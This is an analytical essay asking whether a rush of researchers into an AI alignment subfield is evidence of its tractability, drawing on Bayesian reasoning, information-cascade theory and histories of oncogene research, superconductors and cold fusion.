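# Does a Surge of Researchers into an Alignment Subfield Show That It Is Tractable?

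## What a surge of researchers can and cannot show

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as the systems become more capable. Those in interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Others work on how people can supervise a system that outperforms them, or on how to contain one that may be working against its operators. A smaller group studies the mathematics of agents and their goals. Philanthropic foundations, AI companies and a few governments pay for most of this work, and must divide their money among the subfields without knowing which can succeed.

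Funders can at least see where researchers are going. A *surge* is a fast rise in the number of people, papers or dollars in one subfield relative to the field around it. It usually involves *migration*, the movement of researchers into the subfield. Some are *movers*, who give up other work to come, and some are *newcomers*, for whom it is a first research area. A surge may suggest that the problem is tractable, because the people arriving are able, have looked at the problem more closely than a grant officer can, and are risking years of their careers on it. The question is how much this should change a funder's opinion.

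### Tractable and easy

*Tractability* is how much closer additional work would bring a subfield to solving its main problem. In a crowded subfield, the next hundred people may achieve much less than the first hundred did. *Ease* is how readily work in a subfield yields finished, presentable results, whether or not they help solve that problem. Importance is separate from both. It is how much the world would gain from a solution, and an important problem can still be hopeless.

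Alchemy shows that a field can be easy to work in without being tractable. Around 1600, a patient alchemist could expect to produce new salts, acids and distilling recipes, could write them up for others to copy, and sometimes found something useful. But the goal was to turn base metal into gold, and more work brought that no closer, because no chemical reaction changes one element into another. Counting alchemists or their manuscripts would have measured how easy the work was rather than the prospects of making gold.

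A problem can also be tractable even though each step towards solving it takes years and leaves nothing to show in the meantime. Few doctoral students can take on such a problem, because they need to finish a thesis by a deadline. They can find out within weeks how quickly people in a subfield finish projects, but it may take a decade to find out whether the subfield is tractable. Ease therefore probably influences which subfields researchers move into more than tractability does.

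### The surge as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of an observation, makes the question precise. It is simplest in odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

odds after seeing the surge = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(surge, if tractable) ÷ P(surge, if not tractable)

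The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. People who take a surge as good news tend to consider only how probable a surge is if the subfield is tractable. Suppose that nine in ten tractable subfields attract a surge at some point, but so do eight in ten intractable ones. The ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.8, a little over 1.1, so the funder learns almost nothing about tractability from seeing a surge.

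Ease weakens a surge as evidence of tractability because it also draws researchers into intractable subfields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers ignore tractability and surge into 60% of easy subfields and 20% of difficult ones. Suppose also that 70% of tractable subfields are easy, compared with 50% of intractable ones. A tractable subfield then has a 48% chance of a surge (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) and an intractable one a 40% chance, a ratio of 1.2. A funder who initially gave a subfield a 20% chance of being tractable should raise that to 23% after a surge, or lower it to 18% if there is none.

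So everything turns on what brings people in when tractability does not.

### Money, jobs, tools and prestige

Working scientists have long complained about fashions in their fields. The sociologist Bernard Barber, in *The functions and dysfunctions of "fashion" in science*, an essay of the 1960s, thought the complaint was mostly a label that people stuck on growth they disliked. He wanted causes instead, and he listed several that usually work in combination: new ideas, new methods, new access to data, new recruits, new funds, new posts, and social problems that the public wants science to fix. Only the first few have much to do with whether a problem has become more soluble. Even those are ambiguous, since a new method may make papers easier to produce without touching the main problem. (Joan Fujimura's study of the rush into cancer genes in the 1980s put standardised laboratory tools near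 the centre of the story.)

More money can bring a surge of researchers into a field without any change in the science. The annual US federal budget for oceanography was about $10 million in the early 1950s, $62 million by 1961 and $123 million in fiscal 1963. According to Barber, the field's backers in Washington had used cold-war arguments to make the case for it.

Jobs are an even clearer example, because in one field they ran out. Barber retells a study by Joseph Ben-David and Awraham Zloczower of physiology in nineteenth-century Germany. Between 1855 and 1874 the German-speaking universities were creating separate chairs in the subject, and 26 scientists received a first appointment to one. By then every university had a physiologist. Because the holders were young and stayed for thirty or forty years, only nine people got a chair over the next two decades. Ambitious students went into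 hygiene (one chair in 1873, 19 by 1900), psychiatry and ophthalmology instead. Discoveries relevant to physiology fell from 321 in the twenty years of expansion to 232 in the twenty that followed. It is unlikely that physiology became harder to study in 1875, and Barber quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr's general observation that "abandoned fields are rarely exhausted." A funder who judged physiology's tractability by where researchers were moving would have been misled, at least in part, during the expansion, and again when students left.

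Barber had only one survey, from 1957, of behavioural scientists who had moved into the study of health and medicine. Respondents could choose several incentives, and 62% chose the chance to apply and test the theories and methods of behavioural science, 39% problems of vital importance to human welfare, 24% professional opportunities such as new positions, and 15% the availability of research funds. The funding figure is probably low, since Barber presents it as the share who were willing to say that funding attracted them. The most common answer is about having a good place to use what one already knows, which is closer to ease than to tractability. The second is about importance. None of the four is a judgement that behavioural scientists would soon solve the problems of medicine.

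Barber defended researchers who follow others into a promising area, and his defence deserves some weight. They may be less original than the area's founders but still more original than colleagues who stay with a worn-out line of work. A rush also gets a lot of necessary work done quickly. A surge can therefore be good for a field and still be poor evidence that the field is tractable.

### How sociologists explain migration

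Barber credited Warren Hagstrom's *The Scientific Community* (1965) with a useful beginning on fashion in science. Hagstrom described research as an exchange in which scientists give away their results and receive recognition, which gives them reason to choose topics that already have an audience. Michael Mulkay, in a 1974 paper on migration in science, focused more on the concepts and techniques that movers bring from their old area. The difference between movers and newcomers also matters for the likelihood ratio, because a mover with a working laboratory gives something up and presumably wants a reason to, while a newcomer looking for a thesis topic has nothing to abandon. Barber asked for the proportions of the two in each case. In his own case newcomers seem to have been the larger part, since 58% of those surveyed in 1957 had received their doctorates in the previous six years.

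The most ambitious theory treats the surge as a kind of political campaign. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, asked under what social conditions a movement within science emerges, gains prestige and becomes a stable institution. Luke Muehlhauser's interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014) lists their four conditions: high-status people have a grievance against the prevailing approach; the movement has access to money, posts and equipment; its members have places to meet potential recruits over a sustained period; and it frames its ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field. The conditions do not include the ideas being right or the problem being soluble. Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but do not explain success by themselves, and that the movements that succeed are those whose champions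 organise support. If that is correct, the denominator of the likelihood ratio (the probability of a surge if the subfield is intractable) is large, because an intractable subfield with eminent founders, a rich patron and a good summer school has what it needs to grow. However, the theory rests on selected case studies, and Frickel acknowledged that case studies do not by design yield general knowledge. He wanted comparative work that did not yet exist.

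### Imitation, and how a crowd can know very little

The remaining cause is that people join partly because others have joined, which makes the surge a *bandwagon*. Two economics papers from 1992 showed that a bandwagon can form without the vanity or laziness the word suggests. Perfectly rational people, each trying only to be right, can form a crowd that contains almost no information.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, mentions academics who pick a "hot" topic as one instance of herding, but he illustrates it with a choice of restaurant. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, at 51 to 49. Each person also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's tip, which cancels their own, so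 they follow general opinion and also go to A. They would have done so whichever tip they held, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and is in the same position. All hundred end up in A, though between them they had overwhelming evidence for B.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a two-option model that applies easily to research. Suppose that researchers decide one after another whether to join a subfield. At the outset, the subfield is equally likely to be tractable or not, and joining is worthwhile only if it is tractable. Each researcher has one private signal, such as a pilot experiment or a week with the main papers, that is correct with probability *p*. Each also sees all earlier researchers' choices, but not their reasons.

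The first researcher follows their own signal, so the second can infer it from the first's decision. If the second researcher's signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and the second tosses a coin. If both join, the third knows that the first signal was good and that the second was more likely good than not. A single bad signal cannot outweigh that, so the third joins whatever their own signal is. The third's decision therefore reveals nothing about their signal, and every later researcher learns no more from earlier decisions than the third did, so they all join too. This is an *information cascade*, a run of decisions in which each person rationally copies earlier ones and sets aside private evidence. If the first two researchers both stay away, later researchers stay away for the same reason. If the first two split, their evidence cancels and the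 third is in the same position as the first.

Put in a figure. Let each signal be right 60% of the time, which is perhaps generous for a young subfield. In a tractable subfield the first researcher joins with probability 0.6. The second then joins if the signal is good (0.6) or if it is bad and the coin favours joining (0.4 × 0.5), a total of 0.8. Both join with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The rest follows in the same way:

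| After two researchers | If tractable | If not tractable | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both join; everyone follows | 48% | 28% | 1.71 |
| They split; the next one starts afresh | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| Both stay away; everyone follows | 28% | 48% | 0.58 |

A split only postpones the outcome. By the tenth researcher the chance that no cascade has begun is below one in a thousand. The long-run probability that the cascade is the right one is, in the formula of Bikhchandani and colleagues,

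p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

and with *p* at 0.6 this comes to 0.96 ÷ 1.52, or 63%. One researcher working alone would have been right 60% of the time. The whole crowd adds three percentage points.

For the funder, a surge of this kind has a likelihood ratio of 63 to 37, or about 1.7. If ten researchers had instead each looked at the subfield separately, with signals of the same quality, and all decided to join, each would contribute a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and the ten ratios would multiply to about 58. The two situations can look identical from outside, but a funder who started at 20% should go to 30% in the first and to 94% in the second. The researchers in the model start from even odds and the funder does not, but that doesn't change the ratio, which depends only on how researchers behave in each kind of subfield. Once the cascade has begun, the ratio is still 1.7 even for a crowd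 of a thousand, which is about as much evidence as one and a third independent opinions.

### What loosens the result

The model is deliberately simple. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys three decades of work on how its results change under different assumptions, and three of the complications matter a good deal for research.

For one thing, signals differ in strength. If some researchers, however few, can hold private evidence of almost any strength, someone will eventually have strong enough evidence to go against the crowd. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that under this condition the sequence of choices does settle on the truth. But learning can be so slow that an observer could not tell it from a complete stop, so the theorem offers little reassurance to a funder with a five-year horizon. According to the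 survey, no data could distinguish extremely rare, decisive signals from signals that do not exist.

Published results are a more practical remedy. In a cascade, people see what others do but not why, whereas scientists publish their evidence. If every researcher's evidence became public, later arrivals would pool it and converge on the right answer. Even a little public information helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 that if each person's signal is right 75% of the time, a thousand people end in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. One public release of information per thousand people, no more accurate than one person's signal, raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98. A surge that continues through several years of open, informative results is therefore much better evidence of tractability than one that precedes them. But the results have to bear on the main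 problem. Papers that report only successes, on questions chosen because success was expected, show that those questions are easy without showing whether the subfield is tractable.

Another limit of publication is that it leaves neglected subfields untested. In one example from the survey, everyone sees exactly how well each past choice turned out. Option *a* yields either 1 or −1, and option *b* either 2 or −2. If the early signs favour *a*, and it yields 1, people can go on choosing it forever and never learn that *b* would have yielded 2. Similarly, results accumulate only in the subfields researchers have entered, so success in a crowded subfield is no evidence that a neglected one is intractable.

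If everyone recognises that the first person to join has better information, everyone else will defer at once, and the surge is only as informative as that one person's judgement. A pioneer who is right 90% of the time gives a likelihood ratio of 9, enough to raise the funder's estimate from 20% to 69%. But a pioneer who is right 61% of the time, in a field where everyone else is right 60% of the time, is also enough to set off the cascade, and then the ratio is under 1.6. That is worse than the 1.7 from a crowd of equals, because even the second person's evidence is lost. It is therefore worth finding out who went first and what they had seen, and a pioneer's reputation is only a rough guide to that. When people can choose when to join, the best informed have the least to gain from waiting. In one model in the survey, everybody waits until the best-informed person acts and then joins at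 once, so a sudden surge reflects only that person's opinion, even though its suddenness makes it look more conclusive.

Cascades are also easy to break. Because they rest on a couple of early signals, public news weaker than one person's private evidence can be enough to end them. In a worked example from the 1992 paper, there is a 5% chance that the right choice has changed but a more than 9% chance that behaviour flips. A *collapse*, an abrupt fall in the attention a subfield receives, is therefore also weak evidence about tractability, since people may leave a problem that hasn't changed for reasons about as weak as those that brought them.

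### Cascades in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the theory directly because they hand out the signals and know which choice is right. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people with signals that were right either 5/9 or 6/9 of the time. Cascades formed in every sequence but rarely lasted, and only 8 of the 116 sequences with 40 people kept an unbroken one to the end. When someone broke from a cascade, their own signal contradicted it 84% of the time, so the next person could learn something from the break. Cascades collapsed and formed again, and when they changed direction, they switched from wrong to right more often than the reverse.

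Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and found that people give too much weight to their own evidence. The average player went against a private signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, whereas a rational player would do so at any odds better than even. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, dispute the size of that error. They note that Weizsäcker estimated the quality of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had announced it, and argue that his test can indicate irrationality where there is none.

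Their objection does not undermine Goeree and colleagues' finding that cascades break, which is more useful here. Real people are stubborn, and a crowd of stubborn people contains more private evidence than the model's crowd, so 1.7 is probably too low for a surge of researchers who care only about being right. But many surges may not be like that. The players in these games earned money for choosing correctly and nothing for joining the majority, whereas a young researcher can get a salary, a supervisor and a publication record by joining the majority, whether or not it is right. To the extent that researchers join for those reasons, the ratio falls back towards 1.

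## Oncogene research in the 1980s

An oncogene is a gene that can help turn a normal cell into a cancer cell. Virologists first found oncogenes in viruses that cause tumours in laboratory animals. In the late 1970s some virologists argued that normal cells, including human ones, contain closely related genes, now called *proto-oncogenes*. Many of these help to control when a cell divides. They theorised that damage can turn a proto-oncogene into an oncogene, making the cell multiply without restraint. Meanwhile a few molecular biologists, including Robert Weinberg, were putting DNA from human tumours into healthy cells to find the pieces that made the cells cancerous. By 1983 these biologists believed that they and the virologists had found the same class of genes.

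Cancer is more than a hundred diseases, and separate groups of specialists were studying the roles of chemicals, radiation, hormones, viruses and inheritance. The new theory offered a common explanation, since all of these might work by altering the same genes. Over the next few years, funding and the number of researchers grew rapidly, and a sociologist observed this as it happened.

### Fujimura's study

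Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) draws on material collected up to 1986. She interviewed scientists, technicians, students, research administrators and the managers of a biotechnology company. She also observed university and commercial laboratories, sat in on courses in tumour biology, and read journals, laboratory manuals and suppliers' catalogues. She defined a "scientific bandwagon" as any case in which many people, laboratories and organisations put their resources into one approach to a problem. The definition does not require that people join because others have, and imitation enters her account only in its last stage.

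Her best figures are for funding. In 1983 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) added an oncogene category to its database of funded projects, and listed 54 projects worth $5.5 million. By 1987 it listed 648 projects worth $103.2 million, nearly nineteen times as much money. Some of that growth may be relabelling, because the category was new and applicants soon had good reason to use the word. Figures covering a longer period show that NIH funding for projects on genetic manipulation in cancer research rose about twelvefold, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. The budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of the NIH that pays for most of its cancer research, grew only from $1.2 billion in 1984 to $1.3 billion in 1987, so other work had to shrink. The NCI's director, Vincent DeVita, said in 1983 that chemotherapy research had lost about 30% in six years.

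Fujimura gives no totals for papers or laboratories, but she reports that most oncogene researchers published between two and fifteen articles a year, and she quotes a company founder who saw four or five oncogene articles in *Nature* every week. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, the largest American centre devoted to cancer, replaced its leadership with molecular biologists and turned away from immunology, long before cancer immunotherapy had its own surge.

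### A theory that came with its own tools

In 1973 molecular biologists joined DNA from a bacterium to DNA from a more complex organism, and by 1977 they could use bacteria to copy genes from complex organisms and could read the genes' sequences fairly quickly. Before this, nobody could test a theory of human cancer at the level of DNA. But the methods still required specialists in DNA, and most cancer researchers didn't have that training.

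Over the next five years the methods became routine. Fujimura gives the example of separating DNA fragments by length, which had required a centrifuge and what researchers called "golden hands". Standard electrophoresis equipment, which uses an electric field to pull the fragments through a gel, let ordinary laboratories do it. In 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of procedures. Companies sold the enzymes by post, and a non-profit collection in Maryland supplied DNA samples for little more than the cost of keeping and shipping them. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for a method of sequencing DNA, described giving the method to a student who had never sequenced anything. The student sequenced about 1,000 bases in seven months, and in another six he finished the whole plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) and his thesis. By 1986 machines were doing work that had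 once been enough to earn a doctorate.

A hormone specialist needed the oncogene theory to know what to do with the tools. Fujimura calls the combination of theory and tools a *standardised package*. A laboratory that adopted it knew which genes to look at, how to handle them and how to interpret the result. It could also keep working on its old question. J. Michael Bishop, one of the leading tumour virologists, published a long review in 1983 that proposed experiments linking oncogenes to chemical carcinogenesis, inherited cancers, epidemiology, evolution and normal growth. One senior researcher in Fujimura's study had spent years on how radiation makes cells cancerous, and he kept studying this when he joined the surge. He sent a student to a neighbouring laboratory to learn the DNA techniques, then asked whether radiation works by mutating proto-oncogenes or by moving them.

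Oncogene researchers worked hard to make joining cheap. They started an annual meeting in 1984, and they gave away their *probes*, short pieces of DNA that find a particular gene in a sample. One laboratory had so many requests that a technician spent all day making and posting them, until it handed its stocks to the Maryland collection. (Open tools and courses would later do similar work in interpretability.)

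### Doable problems

Fujimura calls what the package supplied *doable problems*. The problems that oncogene researchers offered to others could be solved with available techniques. A laboratory already had the equipment and staff to work on them, or could get these fairly cheaply, and the answers would satisfy somebody who mattered, such as a funder or a journal.

At the end of 1983, a researcher in an oncogene laboratory said the next steps were obvious: identify a protein involved in making cells cancerous, copy its gene, and sequence the gene. There was always money for sequencing, the researcher said, and "it may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information." A graduate student had moved from immunology to studying an oncogene because his professor told him that was where the funding was. He said he could always change later if the work turned out not to matter.

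A senior investigator was gloomier about the same incentives, which he thought made the science more superficial than it should be. A new assistant professor has many departmental chores and must produce preliminary data quickly and cheaply to get a grant. The young scientist therefore can't take on difficult fundamental problems and makes a small contribution to the bandwagon instead.

Doable problems give a subfield *ease*, and Fujimura's account adds that researchers and their suppliers can create it. Manuals, mail-order enzymes, free probes and earmarked grants made oncogene research much easier between 1977 and 1984, although tumours were as complicated as before. The same tools also made cancer more tractable by letting researchers explain it at a level they could not reach before, which is awkward for a funder. Researchers would probably have come for the tools even if oncogenes had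 turned out to explain very little. Early results could not settle how much oncogenes explained either, since, as Fujimura points out, people who enter a new area are likely to find something interesting whichever way they go.

### Funders, companies and the snowball

The NCI had its own reasons to favour oncogene research. Since 1964 it had run a large programme on the premise that viruses cause many human cancers. It cost almost $1 billion and did not find many such viruses. An outside committee criticised the programme severely in 1974, and the institute broke it up in 1980. Oncogene research had grown out of tumour virology, so DeVita could present it as the return on that money, and he said the knowledge would have justified the whole national cancer budget since 1971. Oncogenes were also easy to promote to Congress. DeVita told Fujimura that congressmen fell asleep when he explained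 molecular genetics, but woke up when he pointed at one of them and said that they both carried genes believed to cause cancer.

The end of the virus programme also pushed people into the field. Tumour virologists had lost funding and faced complaints that their work had done little for human patients, and oncogenes let them apply what they knew to human cells. Many of them gave up little by moving, because their old work was losing its funding anyway.

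Companies entered the field because they feared being late. A research director at Hoffmann-La Roche said that a firm interested in oncogene products could not risk staying out of the race. The founder of Oncor, which sold materials for oncogene research, mostly to other researchers, admitted that there was no clear link yet between oncogenes and clinical use, and said he was gambling that one would emerge.

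Fujimura judged that by 1984 people were joining oncogene research mainly because it was a bandwagon. Earlier arrivals had made posts, trained colleagues, cheap reagents and grants available to newcomers, so joining had become a good decision even for someone who privately doubted the theory. For that reason, the bandwagon was not an information cascade. Fujimura writes that for many new researchers the choice did not depend on whether the work would yield cures. If she is right, the number of people who joined after 1984 is almost no evidence of tractability.

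Fujimura's evidence is limited because she chose which interviews to quote and had no comparison case, such as a subfield with equally convenient tools that attracted nobody. She acknowledged that the role of packages in other bandwagons was an open empirical question. Still, the scientists' admissions that they followed the money are easier to believe because scientists do not usually gain by making them. More importantly, she stopped collecting material in 1986, too early to learn whether the crowd had been right. She developed the account in a 1996 book, *Crafting Science*, which *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* called "bloodless", partly because it leaves out cancer patients. Judging what the surge achieved should start with those patients.

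### What patients got

The best result is in chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues (2026) recount its history in *From fatal disease to functional cure*. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally short chromosome in patients' cells, and in 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces. In the mid-1980s, at the height of the oncogene surge, molecular biologists found that the exchange fuses a gene called *BCR* to *ABL*, the human counterpart of a gene already known from a mouse leukaemia virus. The fused gene makes an enzyme that is permanently switched on and keeps the cells dividing. Many researchers still thought the fused gene might only accompany the disease, until experiments in 1990 showed that it could cause leukaemia in mice by itself.

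Chemists at the drug company Ciba-Geigy had been looking for compounds that block enzymes of this type. Sceptics thought that no drug could block only one of the body's 90 or so such enzymes, or that blocking only one would not be enough to treat a cancer. In the first trial of imatinib, which began in 1998, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who received an adequate dose. The US regulator approved the drug in May 2001.

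The main trial compared imatinib with the best existing drug treatment in newly diagnosed patients. After a median of 19 months, the abnormal chromosome had become undetectable in 74% of patients on imatinib and 8.5% of the others. Ten-year survival was 83.3% with imatinib and 78.8% in the comparison group, but this small gap understates imatinib's benefit because most of the comparison group had switched to it. Before such drugs, fewer than 20% of patients lived ten years.

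Trastuzumab helps many more people, but its effect on each is less dramatic. It is an antibody that attaches to the protein made by *HER2*, an oncogene that has extra copies in 10–20% of early breast cancers. *Trastuzumab for early-stage, HER2-positive breast cancer* (Bradley, Braybrooke and colleagues, 2021) pooled seven randomised trials with 13,864 women. Adding the drug to chemotherapy cut the recurrence rate by 34% and the breast cancer death rate by 33%. Over ten years, that meant 9 fewer recurrences and about 6 fewer breast cancer deaths for every 100 women treated.

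Both drugs depend on knowing which gene drives a tumour, and neither does much for patients whose tumours have a different driver. In the early 1980s, oncogene researchers had raised hopes of one mechanism for all cancers and perhaps a common cure. It is also uncertain how much the surge contributed to the drugs. The leukaemia research began twenty years before the surge, and a few dozen people might have found the fused gene without hundreds of funded projects around them.

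### Harris and the origin of tumours

Scientists disagreed about whether the field had explained how cancer begins. Bishop (2003), in *What Causes Cancer*, presented damage to genes as a unifying explanation of the disease. Two years later the Oxford pathologist Henry Harris argued that the field still had no agreed account of how malignant tumours originate. He wrote that researchers had followed a series of fashionable ideas, each of which had proved inadequate. He listed oncogenes first, followed by the loss of tumour suppressors (genes that restrain growth), mutations in the machinery of cell division, the tumour's blood supply, and the failure of damaged cells to kill themselves. He thought the explanation was mutations that stop cells from maturing.

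Harris had a stake in the question. He had fused cancer cells with normal ones and found that the hybrids were not malignant as long as they kept the normal cell's chromosomes, which suggested that normal cells contain genes that suppress cancer. *Interview with Professor Sir Henry Harris* (Harper, 2007) records how hard it was to persuade anyone of this when "the world was awash with oncogenes". Harris was right about suppressor genes. He traced the effect to a region of one mouse chromosome, but could not identify the gene until the mouse genome appeared in 2002, some twenty years later. By his account, the field rushed into tumour suppressors only after Alfred Knudson's work had pointed to a specific gene that others could then isolate and sequence.

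Harris's cell fusion technique had a use he had not planned. A visitor took it from Oxford to Cambridge, where Georges Köhler used it to make monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of a single antibody. Trastuzumab, one of the best results of oncogene research, is a monoclonal antibody, so it depends partly on a method from the laboratory of Harris, a critic of that research.

Sequencing of whole tumours has produced mixed evidence for Harris's view. Aaltonen, Abascal and colleagues (2020), in *Pan-cancer analysis of whole genomes*, examined 2,658 cancers and found an average of four or five *driver* mutations, which help a cell outgrow its neighbours. They found none in about 5% of tumours, but the presence of driver mutations in the other 95% makes them hard to dismiss as a fashion. *Analysis of 10,478 cancer genomes identifies candidate driver genes* (2024) lists 330 genes in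 which such mutations occur. The mice of 1990 are also a clear exception to Harris's claim that oncogenes do not cause cancer directly.

But few cancers fit the early 1980s picture, in which a small change switches on an oncogene and a tumour follows. Vyatkin, Otnyukov and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive patient-level classification and quantification of driver events in TCGA PanCanAtlas cohorts*, included gains and losses of whole chromosomes in their count of driver events and found about 12 per tumour. On average, only 0.6 of these were single-letter changes in an oncogene.

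Mutations in healthy tissue are a bigger difficulty. Work described in *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer* (2026) found driver mutations in 18–32% of normal cells in sun-exposed eyelid skin, and almost none of these cells will ever form a tumour. Even so, *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development* (Yoshida, 2026) attributes most cancers to mutations that build up over decades, often from early in life. Harris still has a point on the question he cared about most, because it remains unclear which changes are needed to start a tumour, and how many. *Quantifying rate-limiting genetic variation in breast and ovarian tumourigenesis* (2026) acknowledges this uncertainty, and theoretical estimates of the number run from two to ten.

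The dates suggest that researchers were responding to the manuals and the mail-order enzymes. The abnormal chromosome had been in the literature since 1960, but the rush came only in the early 1980s, when these tools arrived. Fujimura thought the bandwagon was already sustaining itself by 1984, yet *Science* that year still described the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancers as circumstantial. A funder who took the crowd of 1984 as a sign that treatments would come would have been right, but imatinib arrived 17 years later and worked only for patients whose tumours had the relevant gene.

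## High-temperature superconductors and cold fusion, 1986 to 1989

It took well over a decade to find out what patients would gain from the oncogene surge. Two rushes in the physical sciences in the late 1980s raised a simpler question, which was whether a reported effect was real. In each, two scientists announced a surprising effect that other laboratories could try to reproduce. Both announcements led at first to packed meetings, excited newspaper coverage and researchers dropping their other work, although high-temperature superconductivity was real and cold fusion almost certainly was not.

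### The superconductor rush

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below its critical temperature. Before 1986 the highest known critical temperature was about 23 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and users generally had to cool superconductors with expensive liquid helium. Then Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's Zurich laboratory, reported superconductivity at up to 35 kelvin in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. That was much higher than physicists had thought possible, according to Physics World's *Rock star physicists*. Bednorz and Müller cautiously began the title of their paper with the word "Possible".

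The rush started only after another group had repeated the work. Rowell (1991), in *High-Temperature Superconductivity*, recalls that the moment many in the field remember came in early December 1986, when experimenters from the University of Tokyo announced in Boston that they had confirmed the Zurich result. Early in 1987 Paul Chu and his colleagues found superconductivity at 93 kelvin in a related oxide containing yttrium. Nitrogen boils at 77 kelvin, so laboratories could now cool a superconductor with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and easy to handle. The physicist Brian Schwartz says that other groups confirmed the yttrium result immediately.

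On the evening of 18 March 1987, the American Physical Society held a session on the new superconductors at the New York Hilton. Physics Today reported that about 2,000 people squeezed into rooms designed for 1,000, and hundreds more watched on closed-circuit television in the corridors. Physicists came to call it the Woodstock of physics. Two of the society's journals had already received about 420 manuscripts between them, some delivered by hand. The editors appointed an anonymous panel of five reviewers and exchanged papers with them by overnight mail.

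Barth and Marx, in *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors*, counted about 65,000 articles and patents on this family of copper oxides by March 2006, of which only 25 dated from before 1986. Output peaked around 1989. National funding came a little after the surge of researchers. Nowotny and Felt (1997), in *The context of the discovery*, a chapter of the main history of the episode, describe an intense period of unconventional behaviour among scientists and high hopes in the press, then a cooling-down that prepared the way for national research programmes. By then, laboratories had confirmed that the effect existed.

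### The cold fusion rush

Nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees because nuclei repel each other. On 23 March 1989 the University of Utah announced at a press conference that two chemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, had achieved fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. One electrode was made of palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of deuterium. They said the cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. The university said in its press release that the discovery would be "relatively easy to make into a usable technology".

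Fleischmann was one of the world's leading electrochemists, the equipment was simple, and scientists had recently learned from superconductors that a result they could not explain could still be true. Within hours, scientists around the world were trying to repeat the experiment, according to *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a report to the US Energy Department by a panel of its Energy Research Advisory Board. The panel estimated that Americans spent several tens of millions of dollars on such attempts in about seven months.

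The first reports were encouraging. Around 10 April a group at Texas A&M University announced excess heat, and another at the Georgia Institute of Technology announced neutrons, which fusion should release. The Georgia group withdrew its claim three days later, after finding that its detectors gave false readings when they warmed up. The Texas group withdrew its claim when members of the panel visited in June, and the panel's final report lists it among the laboratories that found no excess heat. On 1 May the American Physical Society held a session on cold fusion in Baltimore, and eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the Utah claim dead.

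On 7 April, fifteen days after the press conference and before the Baltimore session, the Utah legislature set aside $5 million, most of it for a National Cold Fusion Institute. The institute opened in August, three months after the session, and its backers asked Congress for another $25 million. In 1990 the university's president announced an anonymous gift of $500,000, which the state council overseeing the money took as a sign that outside investors were becoming interested. The gift was later found to have come from the university itself. *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that four outside scientists had reviewed the Utah experiments and found evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it. The institute ran out of money and closed in June 1991.

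By July 1989, a draft report by the Energy Department's advisers already called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. The final version in November advised against any special programme or research centre, though the panel was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments.

### Measuring the two effects

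A physicist could make one of the new superconductors by grinding powders together and baking them. A working sample lost all electrical resistance below its critical temperature and expelled magnetic fields. Few other things produce both effects together, so a capable group could find out fairly quickly whether it had a superconductor, and a sceptical visitor could check the result.

Excess heat was much harder to establish. In an open cell, some of the electrical energy splits heavy water into gases, which carry that energy away as they escape. Experimenters calculated this loss, subtracted it from the electrical input, and counted any heat above the remainder as excess. If some of the gas recombined inside the cell, it released its energy there as heat, which could be miscounted as excess. In most cases the claimed excess was well below the amount subtracted, so a modest error in that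 amount could matter. Closed cells avoid this problem by recombining all the gas, and most experimenters who used them found no excess heat.

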